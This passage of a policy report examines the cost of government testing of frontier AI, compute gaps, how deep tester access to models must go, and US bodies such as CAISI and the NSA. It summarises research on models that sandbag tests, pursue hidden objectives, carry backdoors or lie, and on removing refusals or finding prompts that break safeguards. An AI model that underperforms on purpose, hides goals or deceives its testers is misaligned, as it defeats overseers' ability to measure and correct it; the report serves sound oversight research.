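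High costs at launch may be temporary. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply to Ord, estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. For example, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score 27% on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to do the same eight months later. Each GPT-5.2 token was more expensive, so the cost fell by less than the token count, about threefold, or roughly fivefold at an annual rate.

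### Expensive to test, soon cheap to use

In the May 2025 talk *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, Cottier pointed out that thorough testing of new abilities might cost millions of dollars a year, but that the same abilities would soon become cheap for anyone to use. Governments that wait to run those tests might not foresee effects that are only a year or two away.

Suppose an agent needs $2,600, the price of one of Epoch AI's largest coding runs, to complete a difficult cyberattack. If the price falls 13-fold a year, the same attack would cost $200 after one year and about $15 after two. If it falls fivefold a year, the attack would cost about $100 after two years. A testing body could save money by waiting for the price to drop, but it would then learn that the attack was possible around the time many criminals could afford it.

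Cottier estimated that the price fell between 9- and 900-fold a year. Epoch AI later wrote that the underlying data did not account for reasoning models and were probably unusually vulnerable to contamination. Even a fivefold yearly fall is fast compared with the time governments take to pass a law or secure critical systems, so the argument doesn't depend on the high end of that range.

A more serious objection is that benchmarks exaggerate how quickly abilities spread. Developers often make cheap models by distillation, training a small model to imitate a larger one. According to Epoch AI, heavily distilled models do disproportionately well on benchmarks but seem more brittle in general, and some abilities may require a model above a certain size. A cheap model that matches an expensive one on exam questions may therefore be worse at breaking into a real network. Even when a company's model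 is cheap, a criminal has to get past its refusals and monitoring, while someone with a copy of an open-weight model can try to remove the safeguards altogether.

Cottier's point is a good reason to test a new model thoroughly around its release, then check regularly whether cheaper and open-weight models have caught up. The first test gets more expensive each year, but the later checks get cheaper because the level of ability they test for stays fixed.

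### Public and private computing power

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) collected public information on about 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to early 2025, each with at least 1% of the performance of the leading system at the time. Companies' share of the total performance rose from about 40% to 80%, while the share owned by governments and universities fell from about 60% to 15%. The remainder belonged to joint projects.

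Epoch AI estimates that total public computing power grows 1.8-fold a year and private computing power 2.7-fold. In March 2025, the largest known public machine, El Capitan in California, had 22% of the performance of the largest private one, xAI's Colossus. Colossus cost an estimated $7 billion, compared with about $600 million for El Capitan.

The data cover only an estimated 10 to 20% of the world's AI supercomputing power, but governments publish more about their machines than companies do, so the true private share is probably even higher. The more important limitation is that the study measures only who owns the machines. Pilz and colleagues note that public bodies can rent private machines through cloud services, so a government that owns 15% of the hardware can use more than 15% of the computing.

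The capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. The largest is now Colossus 2, a private site in Memphis with the capacity of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). If each of Isambard-AI's 5,448 chips is roughly equal to an H100, Colossus 2 has about 275 times the British machine's capacity. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

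In the wider market, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 but has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

Spending by individual developers is rising faster than that. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

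### Two calculations

The UK government plans to expand the AIRR 20-fold over five years. This sounds like very fast growth, but the yearly rate is:

20^(1/5) ≈ 1.8

The AIRR would therefore grow 1.8-fold a year, the same as Epoch AI's estimate of past growth in public computing power. If the industry grew 2.5-fold a year over the same period, it would expand by:

2.5^5 ≈ 98

The AIRR would be 20 times larger and the industry 98 times larger, so the AIRR's size relative to the industry would fall to about a fifth of what it was. The comparison is rough because the 2.5-fold figure measures chips sold each quarter, while the AIRR's target measures total capacity. But if sales keep growing at a steady rate, total capacity eventually grows at about the same rate. If industry growth slowed to twofold a year, the industry would expand only 32-fold, and the AIRR would keep more than 60% of its relative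 size.

Better chips would account for much of the AIRR's expansion. Epoch AI estimates that AI chip performance per dollar has improved by 49% a year since 2023. At that rate, the same money would buy about seven times as much computing power after five years. A 20-fold increase over those five years would then require yearly spending on chips to rise only about 2.7-fold, or 22% a year. Newer chips are also especially good at running agents. According to Epoch AI, the capacity of the world's chips to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while their computing power grew 2.6-fold. A public computer therefore falls behind faster at running agents than its chip count suggests, unless its operators replace its chips regularly.

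The second calculation concerns money. Suppose a testing body spends 7% of its budget on compute, the total budget stays flat, and the body keeps running the same number of equally thorough tests on the newest models. If costs rise by a fixed factor each year, compute fills the whole budget after:

years = ln(1 / 0.07) / ln(yearly cost increase)

Compute would use up the whole budget in about two and a half years if costs triple each year, or in about 11 months if they rise 18-fold a year. Other spending would have to shrink well before then. With costs tripling, compute would take 21% of the budget after one year and 63% after two, leaving 60% less for staff and everything else than at the start.

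A growing budget only delays the point at which compute uses all of it, unless the budget grows as fast as compute costs. If the budget rose by half each year while costs tripled, compute would go from 7% of the budget to all of it in just under four years. If the budget doubled each year, this would take about six and a half years, but few public bodies can expect their funding to double even once or twice. If a body only tracked a fixed level of ability and prices fell fivefold in a year, compute would shrink from 7% of a flat budget to 1.4%. Most testing bodies need to track fixed levels of ability and also test the newest models, so their total costs will depend on how often they test the newest models thoroughly.

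### Does a wider gap mean weaker oversight?

A widening gap in computing power between companies and governments doesn't by itself mean that public testing will fail. Companies use their chips to train new models, run experiments and serve millions of customers, and a testing body does little of this. It needs enough computing power to examine a few models each year, and that amount depends on the number of models and the length of the tests, not on how many chips the companies own.

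Running week-long tests in four fields on ten models a year would cost about $15 million in tokens, by the previous section's estimate. Anthropic spends that much on compute and infrastructure in less than three and a half hours, at its current rate of nearly $40 billion a year. If the cost of those tests tripled each year for two years, it would reach $135 million, or a little over a day of Anthropic's current spending. A small testing body would struggle to pay that, but it would be a minor expense for a national government.

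More public chips would also do little to solve this problem, because closed models run on their developers' hardware. Even if the AIRR grew 98-fold, AISI couldn't run a closed model on it without the weights. Larger public supercomputers help more with research on open-weight models and with experiments that involve training.

A testing body that needs more chips can rent them. Epoch AI estimates that the top frontier developers probably use less than half of the world's AI computing power. That could change, because Anthropic's and OpenAI's computing power is growing faster than the world's total. If they take a much larger share within a few years, governments may have to pay more or wait longer for chips.

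Testers can also respond to rising costs by testing less often. If the cost of a thorough test triples each year and spending on tests stays flat, a body that can afford ten this year can afford three next year and one the year after. This may be acceptable if the body reserves thorough tests for models that are clearly more capable than their predecessors and uses quick checks for the rest. But a quick check could miss a sudden jump in ability, as a test with a low token budget would have on AISI's simulated company network.

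Testing more selectively can save money. A body that focuses on a few dangerous abilities doesn't need to run every new model through general tests of mathematics and medicine. It can also stop increasing token budgets on tests where more tokens no longer help. But these savings happen only once or twice, while costs may keep multiplying each year. If a better choice of tasks cuts a testing bill by two-thirds and costs then triple over the next year, the bill returns to its original level.

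The gap in computing power matters most when a government wants to confirm that a model can't do something, because it may have to spend as much as the developer. The gap also limits research on how training produces dangerous behaviour, because the small models a public body can afford to train may not behave like the largest ones. A hostile state may also spend far more on a single attack than a testing body spends on the test meant to anticipate it.

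Private ownership also makes it harder for governments to know what to test. Pilz and colleagues warn that companies publish less about their research than public laboratories do, so governments may struggle to track new abilities as they appear. They suggest requiring companies to report the performance of their largest supercomputers and the total extent of their infrastructure. Such reporting would cost governments far less than building machines of the same size and could give testing bodies earlier notice of when a much larger model is likely to arrive.

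## How deep must access to a model go, and can more computing make up for less?

How deep a tester's access must go depends on the purpose of the test. To measure whether a model can carry out a cyberattack, a tester mostly needs to use a version that doesn't refuse and read its outputs and reasoning. To find out whether a model is hiding an ability, or misbehaves only in rare situations, a tester may need to fine-tune it or study its internals and training data. More computing can make up for some missing access, but it can't recover information that never reaches the outputs. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured this trade-off, though on much simpler tests than governments run.

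### What a tester can do at each depth

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) took the terms black-box, grey-box and white-box access from software testing. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divided each type of access into smaller steps.

With black-box access, a tester sends prompts and reads the outputs. Any customer can do this once a model is on sale, but a developer can offer testers much more without revealing the model's internals. It can show them the model's full reasoning, which helps them tell whether the model failed at a task or withheld help. It can also switch off the filters that screen prompts and answers, or supply a "helpful-only" version that hasn't been trained to refuse harmful requests. If the public version refuses to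 explain how to grow a dangerous virus, testers can't tell from the refusal whether the model could explain it.

With grey-box access, a tester also sees some internal signals. The most useful are often log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to choose each token. Suppose a model picks the correct answer to a dangerous multiple-choice question 30% of the time. A tester who sees only outputs would have to ask about 2,100 times to estimate that figure with a standard error of one percentage point:

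0.3 × 0.7 / 0.01² = 2,100

A tester who can see the model's probabilities can read how likely an answer is after asking once, so deeper access replaces a known amount of computing in this case. This works only for short answers that the model gives without reasoning first. An agent working for hours can take too many paths for anyone to add up their probabilities.

Grey-box access can also include some of the model's activations, the numbers its layers produce as it processes text. Charnock and colleagues count fine-tuning as grey-box if the tester supplies examples and the developer runs the training, while Casper and colleagues count all fine-tuning as white-box.

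With white-box access, a tester can read and change all of a model's activations, retrain it towards any goal, and use gradients, which show how a small change to the model's input or weights would change its output. Gradients let the tester calculate which prompts are likely to break a safeguard instead of guessing. The tester doesn't need a copy of the weights if the developer's servers run the tester's procedures and return the results, an arrangement Casper and colleagues call "de facto white-box" access.

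### Information and time

Charnock and colleagues treat information and time as separate dimensions of access. Useful information includes what the training data contained, which tools the released model will have, the results of the developer's own tests, and how the safeguards work. For example, a tester who knows that some dangerous biology got through the developer's data filters can write questions about those topics.

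Outside testers have often had little time. The EU's Code of Practice treats at least 20 working days as appropriate for most model evaluations, but outside testers of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, including AISI, had a week or less in 2025. Charnock and colleagues write that testers with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests, build a scaffold for the model or repeat failed runs, and are mostly limited to reusing existing tests and finding obvious problems.

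The paper combines the three dimensions into three access levels:

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Black-box, with reasoning, helpful-only versions and filters that testers can switch off | Adds log-probabilities, classifier responses and fine-tuning on the tester's data | Adds all activations and gradients, and fine-tuning towards any goal |
| Information | System prompt, topics left out of training, details of safeguards | Adds the developer's test methods and non-public tool settings | Adds a breakdown of the training data and full internal test reports |
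| Time | At least 20 working days | At least 20 working days | More than 20 working days |
| Suggested use | Minor updates and low-risk models | Large jumps in ability | Step changes in ability, or release decisions that depend on the results |

Even Level 1 gives testers far more access than customers get, and the testers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had everything in it except enough time. Charnock and colleagues think developers could offer Level 2 today. As of January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box methods on a closed model, so the case for Level 3 rests mainly on research with open-weight models.

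They also write that the dimensions "do not appear to be substitutable". They give the example of a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave, which may be very hard to find from outputs even if the tester has the whole training dataset. But they allow for partial trades. For example, a tester with little time can get more precise results from fewer runs if the developer shares log-probabilities.

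### The evidence that depth matters

Casper and colleagues mainly argue that a model can receive so many possible inputs that black-box testers can find a failure but can rarely rule one out. White-box methods offer other kinds of evidence. For example, a tester might worry that a model flatters users by agreeing with their politics. The tester might find no examples in sample conversations, but could have missed them. If nothing in the model's activations distinguishes conservative users from liberal ones, the tester has a stronger reason to think the model treats them alike.

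Fine-tuning can also reveal abilities that a developer has tried to remove. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which a small number of new training examples undid a model's safety training. This matters most for models whose weights might leak or that customers can fine-tune.

The paper concedes that black-box attacks on language models can compete with white-box ones, and that prompts written by people are among the most effective attacks. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that an informative audit needs at least black-box access, which carries fewer risks than deeper access and gives results that reflect how the system would behave in use. *AI Integrity* (2026), a report on backdoors and hidden loyalties in AI models, argues that black-box testing alone is insufficient for national security because it is unlikely to uncover some kinds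 of tampering.

An experiment from 2025 is often cited in favour of deeper access. Samuel Marks of Anthropic and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, then challenged four teams to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four succeeded. According to Goyal and colleagues, a team with the weights and training data found the objective, while the team with only interface access failed. The result is suggestive, but only one team was limited to the interface. The comparison also can't show whether the weights or the training data made the difference, and a developer could share one without the other.

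Later experiments gave more mixed results. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a study by AISI, Anthropic and the research group FAR.AI, examined sandbagging, in which a model performs worse on a test than it could. One team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged. Another team spent 160 person-hours trying to identify those two from the models' outputs and activations, and classified only one of the five models correctly. With 80 more hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly. Guessing would have classified 2.5 correctly on average.

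Training access was still valuable, because fine-tuning on a single correct answer restored the full performance of both sandbagging models. It also improved some models that were not sandbagging, so it was a poor way to detect sandbagging. But a government assessing how dangerous a model could be needs to see the model's best performance more than it needs to know whether the model was sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues warn that their models, which were taught to underperform, may be easier to restore than models that underperform strategically without being taught to.

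Sheshadri and colleagues tested auditing tools on a larger scale. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests. An AI agent investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. It identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone and in 58.0% with the best black-box tool. Tools that read or changed activations did worse than the best black-box tools, and one meant to make models more honest cut the success rate to 22.3%.

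The best tools used a second AI model to write many varied prompts and collect the replies. When the agent had to write the prompts itself, the same methods worked no better than chat. Extra model calls and better software therefore raised success by roughly 17 to 23 percentage points without any access to internals. An ordinary chat window still wouldn't have been enough, because the tools made models continue raw text, finish an answer the tester had begun or write the user's next message, and a developer has to allow such requests.

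These results don't settle whether white-box access is worth having. The investigating agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and often failed to make sense of noisy internal signals. A stronger agent or a human expert might do better. The behaviours also came from narrow training, which may make them easier to find than problems that emerge during normal training. On the hardest models, which had learned their behaviour from example conversations and had the most effective training against confessing, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points.

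### Measuring an exchange rate

Goyal and colleagues wanted to know how much of one resource could replace another. Their method starts with a task for which the researchers already know the right answer. They train a probe, a small neural network that tries to work out the answer from whatever the tester can see. They then vary three things: access to the model's internals, the number of queries, and the size of the probe, which stands for compute. Each combination gets a score:

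P(access, data, compute) = the best score of any probe design they tried

A level curve joins all the combinations of data and access that have the same score. If one point on the curve has more data and less access than another, a tester could trade data for access, and the differences in data and access between the two points give the exchange rate.

The team applied this method to three tasks:

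| | Fairness | Manipulation | Lie detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | How differently does a model treat two groups? | Did the developer report the model's real response? | Is the model's reply a lie? |
| Models | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B, Qwen 72B |
| Data | 4 to 100 queries per estimate | 1 to 1,400 queries per model | 100 to 3,000 transcripts per model |
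| Probe size | 500 to 200,000 parameters | 500 to 100,000 parameters | About 1,200 to 30,000 parameters |

In the fairness task, the probe estimates the gap between a yes-or-no classifier's average predictions for two groups. If a lender's model approves 60% of one group and 50% of the other, the gap is 0.10. Larger probes cut the average error in this estimate by 0.02 to 0.10, and more queries had a similar effect for all but the smaller probes. Deeper access cut the error by only 0.01 to 0.03. Because the gap is a property of the model's outputs, a tester who collects enough of them has little need to examine its internals.

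Access mattered most in the manipulation task, where a dishonest developer answers a query with the model's response to a different input. The researchers scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen manipulated response higher than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. Probes given only the yes-or-no prediction stayed at about 0.5 however much data or compute they had. Access to the raw score behind the prediction added 0.08 on average, the last hidden layer 0.06 and the first hidden layer 0.05. More queries helped up to about 100 per model.

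Lie detection is the closest of the three to frontier testing. The researchers used existing transcripts in which a user asks whether a statement is true, and hidden instructions tell the model either to answer honestly or to deceive. In one, Llama describes Bishkek, the capital of Kyrgyzstan, as a traditional dish. The probe sees the question and the reply but never the instructions. These are the average AUROC scores across the four language models, using the largest probe:

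| Transcripts | Reply text only | With log-probabilities | With one hidden layer as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.698 | 0.727 | 0.924 |
| 560 | 0.806 | 0.847 | 0.965 |
| 1,800 | 0.850 | 0.891 | 0.978 |
| 3,000 | 0.863 | 0.904 | 0.981 |

A tester who sees only text scores 0.850 with 1,800 transcripts, while one who also sees log-probabilities scores 0.847 with 560. Seeing log-probabilities therefore let the tester reach nearly the same score with about a third as many transcripts. A developer who refused to share log-probabilities could, in principle, make up for it by allowing the tester three times as many queries.

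The hidden layer was much harder to replace with extra transcripts. On average, 3,000 transcripts with log-probabilities gave a lower score than 100 transcripts with one hidden layer. The ratio varied widely between models. On Mistral, 3,000 transcripts without the layer matched 180 with it, a ratio of about 17 to 1. On Gemma they matched 100, and on Llama and Qwen they fell short of 100. A rule that set one ratio for all models would therefore give some testers too little. Nearly all the benefit came from the hidden layer closest to the output, so a developer might meet the needs of this kind of tester by sharing only that layer's activations.

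More computing could make up for less data, but not for less access to the model. The largest probe was 25 times the size of the smallest. With reply text only, it scored 0.829 on 1,000 transcripts, the same as the smallest probe on 3,000. But when both had 3,000 transcripts, the largest probe without log-probabilities (0.863) scored below the smallest probe with them (0.875).

### What the exchange rates leave out

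The study's "compute" has little to do with the computing that testing bodies pay for. Training one stage of a lie-detection probe took about 23 seconds of GPU time on average, while one of Epoch AI's coding runs lasted 19 days. The task was also easy, since a logistic regression, which has no hidden layers, did about as well as the best probes. So the finding that compute adds little applies to interpreting signals that a tester has already collected. It doesn't show that a testing body could cut its token budget for agents, or that a larger budget couldn't make up for missing access.

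The study also tests access only up to the model's activations. It doesn't measure the value of fine-tuning, training data or a version of the model without refusals, which may matter more to governments. The tester also didn't choose new queries based on earlier answers, as a human investigator would.

Even for lie detection, the trade-offs between access and computing may not hold in a real audit. The researchers trained their probes on lies that a model was instructed to tell, then tested them on other kinds, such as a model falsely denying that it knew the answer to a dangerous question. With the most data and the deepest access, the average score fell from 0.99 on the instructed lies to 0.67 on the new ones. On one kind of lie, the probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than guessing. At every level of access to hidden layers, more training data made the results on new lies slightly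 worse on average, perhaps because the probes had learned details specific to the instructed lies. A government can't know in advance how a new model will deceive it, so the results on new lies are a better guide than the high scores in the table.

For tests of dangerous abilities, the most valuable access is probably to a version of the model that does not refuse requests. If a model refuses to plan an attack, a test with a budget of 100 million tokens mostly measures how well its safeguards hold. The tester can use those tokens to look for prompts that get past the safeguards, but will still not know whether a poor result reflects the model's limits or partial refusals. Once the model cooperates, testers can use a larger budget to measure its ability.

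Deeper access can also increase the need for computing. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes how METR and the safety group Redwood Research investigated OpenAI's agents after the Hugging Face hack. The investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices and stayed for six. They had about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries to analyse, far too many to read, so they used AI agents, which were often unreliable. The analysis used about $400,000 of API credits, slightly more than an earlier section's estimate for a full set of week-long coding tests. The investigators still couldn't query the model at the centre of the incident.

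### Why developers limit access

Developers' most serious concern is theft. Outsiders who connect to a model over the internet need credentials, which attackers can steal. Deeper access raises the risk, because a thief might copy the weights or remove safety controls. Even log-probabilities can reveal trade secrets, since researchers have used them to work out details of a closed model's size and design. A dishonest tester could also misuse a helpful-only version, for example to plan a cyberattack.

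Testers who work inside a company may overhear its plans or learn how its engineers solve problems, then take that knowledge to a competitor. The company's staff must also spend time vetting them, preparing secure devices and workspaces, and answering their questions. Long tests can delay a release, and the model may change so much during testing that the results no longer describe the product.

Some companies have also argued that deeper access isn't needed. Casper and colleagues cite Google, which told the EU in 2021 that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance, such as testing its inputs and outputs, than direct access to its source code. Goyal and colleagues' results support that view for fairness but contradict it for manipulation.

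The proposed safeguards mostly come from other industries. Developers can keep the weights on their own servers, give testers only the permissions they need, log what they do, and cut off access when the test ends. Testers can write their code on a mock version of the model, then submit it to run on the real one. For the most sensitive work, they can use company devices in a secure room and leave their notes for review. Confidentiality agreements and waiting periods before testers join a competitor would limit what they pass on. Some senior US bank examiners have to wait a year before working for a bank they supervised. Standard contracts and a single contact person would save staff time.

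These measures answer the trade-secret objection fairly well. Casper and colleagues note that AI companies regularly recruit researchers from one another, so employees may spread more know-how than testers would. The risk to the weights is harder to dismiss because a single theft could be irreversible. That is a good reason to begin with access that doesn't expose the model's internals, such as helpful-only versions, full reasoning and more time.

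Safeguards offer less protection against embarrassment and lawsuits. Testers might discover that a monitoring system the company has praised in public doesn't work, and a court could demand the testers' records. A US federal court, for example, ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. Charnock, Williams and colleagues suggest letting developers redact sensitive details, but not findings that are merely unfavourable, and accept that companies must bear much of the remaining risk. While access stays voluntary, developers that open their systems take on a risk that competitors can avoid by refusing.

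## What do US government testers have?

The main US testing body, CAISI, had a budget of about $15 million in fiscal 2026. It employs respected researchers and gets early access to models from five developers, but no developer or federal agency has to act on its findings. That same year, the White House showed that it could stop or delay the release of a frontier model. The president also assigned the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects classified networks, to decide which models the government should review early. CAISI had only a small part in these decisions.

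### CAISI's money, staff and computing

Congress appropriated up to $10 million for CAISI for fiscal 2026, which ended on 30 September. IFP's figure of $15 million includes half of a $10 million loan from the federal Technology Modernization Fund that covered fiscal 2025 and 2026. The loan was mainly for building tools and testing models so that federal agencies could adopt AI safely, a narrower purpose than CAISI's current work. Unless other funding replaces the loan, CAISI is back to $10 million a year, the figure ABC News gave in November.

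The president's budget request for fiscal 2027 would have raised this to $27 million, with an $11 million base and $16 million for faster testing of frontier systems, evaluations of Chinese models and assessments of AI progress. The administration drew up the request before the release of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The House Appropriations Committee's ceiling for CAISI was $20 million, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, written in mid-2026. Some House members tried to authorise far more in a separate bill, but a procedural rule limited them to that amount. The bill would only permit the spending, and Congress would still have to appropriate the money.

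ABC News puts CAISI's budget at about an eighth of AISI's, while Transformer reports that AISI's is almost six times CAISI's. Both ratios fit a British budget of $80 million to $90 million if ABC News used CAISI's $10 million appropriation and Transformer used its $15 million total. Transformer also reports that AISI has more than three times as many staff as CAISI.

IFP's costing method gives a rough idea of how many people CAISI can afford. It assumes about $350,000 a year per person, including benefits and support, then adds 10% for other overheads. Contracts and grants add another 10% of the resulting sum and compute adds 8%:

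total budget = staff cost × 1.10 × 1.18

| Yearly budget | Where the figure comes from | Staff it could support | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | Regular appropriation | 22 | $0.7 million |
| $15 million | Fiscal 2026, including the loan | 33 | $1.0 million |
| $20 million | House ceiling | 44 | $1.4 million |
| $27 million | Request for fiscal 2027 | 59 | $1.8 million |

CAISI may divide its money differently, and little is publicly known about its computing. If it spent $1 million a year on compute, it could pay for more than 30 rounds of the cyber tests costed earlier at $30,000 each, but fewer than three rounds of the week-long coding tests at $378,000. Running week-long tests in four fields on ten models would use up the centre's whole 2026 budget. The money would pay for more tests if CAISI had free use of the developers' models or time on another agency's computers.

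### What developers let CAISI test

The institute that became CAISI announced its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, under the Biden administration. The agreements gave it access to each company's major new models before and after public release. On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated the two older agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. The Trump administration had until then favoured rapid innovation without guardrails, and Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called the new agreements a sharp change.

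By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. Developers also supply versions with reduced safeguards, probably the most useful kind of access for testing dangerous abilities.

Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reports that CAISI can also test models in classified settings. There, a tester can compare a model's answer about a weapon with secret information without exposing either. OpenAI's *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework* acknowledges that no private company can match the federal government's access to classified intelligence, its expertise in defending against chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, or its secure computing environments.

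The agreements remain voluntary, and the five companies that have them don't include Meta or Nvidia, which also work on frontier models. Outsiders also know little about the terms. The 2024 agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Later in May the Commerce Department took down the part of its website that described the three new agreements, without explanation.

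Transformer points out that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by AISI but none found by CAISI. CAISI may have found less, or it may have found problems in classified tests that the companies can't describe in public. It has the expertise to find such problems, since its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead work on aligning models at OpenAI.

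CAISI's access also doesn't extend to the rest of the government. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) went without Claude Mythos for weeks after its release. Unlike CAISI, CISA needed to find out which of the systems it protects the model could break into, so that their owners could repair them before attackers had similar tools.

### A director removed and an order delayed

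In April 2026, the month Anthropic announced Mythos, the White House removed CAISI's newly chosen director, Collin Burns, after four days. Burns was a respected researcher who had worked at Anthropic, and Transformer links his removal partly to the administration's hostility towards the company, which had been in a dispute with the Pentagon since February. Chris Fall replaced Burns and resigned three months later (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 21 July 2026). Arvind Raman, who runs CAISI's parent agency, NIST, became acting director and still held both jobs in November.

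Trump planned to sign an executive order on advanced AI on 21 May but rejected the draft hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns. He signed a scaled-back version in private on 2 June, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a briefing by the lobbying firm BGR.

### Executive Order 14409 and the NSA

The order, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to set up a voluntary system with these steps:

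1. Agencies develop classified benchmarks of how well models can carry out cyberattacks, and set a threshold.
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is above the threshold.
3. The director of the NSA decides whether to call it a "covered frontier model", after consulting other security and technology officials.
4. The developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing a covered model to other trusted partners.
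5. The developer and the government choose those partners together, to help protect critical infrastructure.

Thirty days is close to the EU code's 20 working days and would be long enough for a 19-day run like Epoch AI's if the run started within the first 11 days. But 30 days is a maximum, so a developer could offer only five. The period ends when trusted partners get the model, so officials might have more time before a general release.

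The order covers only cyber abilities. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not count as covered. The Congressional Research Service notes that developers could also decline to take part, and that the review could be too short to find the risks. It adds that the order relies on existing budgets and leaves unclear what resources agencies will have for the benchmarks.

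The order doesn't name CAISI. NIST's director consults on the system's design but is not among the officials whom the NSA's director must consult about a particular model. CAISI had tested unreleased models before the order, although the law firm Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the order the administration's first direct engagement with testing models before release. The order was new in that it put an intelligence agency in charge of the threshold and tied the review to a model's release date.

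| Part of government | Role in frontier AI after June 2026 |
|---|---|
| CAISI, in the Commerce Department | Tests models under voluntary agreements, without power over their release |
| NSA, in the Defense Department | Helps build the classified cyber benchmarks and decides which models are covered |
| CISA, in the Department of Homeland Security | Helps design the voluntary system and helps agencies and infrastructure operators get defensive tools |
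| Treasury Department | Helps design the system and leads a clearinghouse for software flaws |
| Commerce Department leadership | Can restrict models through export controls |
| White House | Coordinates the agencies and negotiates directly with developers |

Involving the NSA makes sense because its staff know how real cyberattacks work, including methods that CAISI could never put in a public test. A separate directive of 5 June, National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, also gave the NSA's AI Security Center a role in working with industry to secure data centres and advanced AI, which could include joint testing.

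However, the same directive tells national security agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to their own staff. The NSA therefore judges models that it may also want to use. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no independent expert can catch mistakes. It also criticises the lack of published criteria for choosing trusted partners. A partner can start repairing its systems earlier than other companies, and companies left out can't tell why the government didn't choose them.

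### The export-control order

The executive order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing of new models. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's two most advanced models, Claude Mythos 5 and the version open to the public, Claude Fable 5. Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable. US export law can treat giving a foreigner access to a technology as an export, even inside the United States. Anthropic withdrew both models, presumably because it couldn't reliably tell which users were foreign. They returned on 1 July, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026).

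CAISI seems to have tested the model a few days before it went offline, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on its abilities, but neither appears to have had much influence. The Commerce Department formally made the decision, but Transformer says it came out of a struggle between people close to the president, including Sacks, Chief of Staff Susie Wiles and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Wiles and Bessent later pressed the department to work with Anthropic on restoring access. The decision also can't have been based on the executive order's threshold, since agencies had until 1 August to set one.

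Two weeks after the controls, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6, at the government's request, to a small group of partners. According to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), the company saw this as the best way to work with the administration towards a wider release, but didn't want government vetting of users to become permanent. On 8 July, 12 days later, the administration reportedly cleared the model for a broad launch.

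In June, while officials were making these decisions, the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. Outsiders could therefore see that the government had held back a model, but not whether its testers had found a reason to do so. Congress began asking about the halt in August.

### The framework nobody outside can read

An official cited in Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (2026) said the White House finished the voluntary framework by its deadline at the start of August. The White House then refused to publish the framework. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that it was still unpublished on 10 September, and The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about it in early November.

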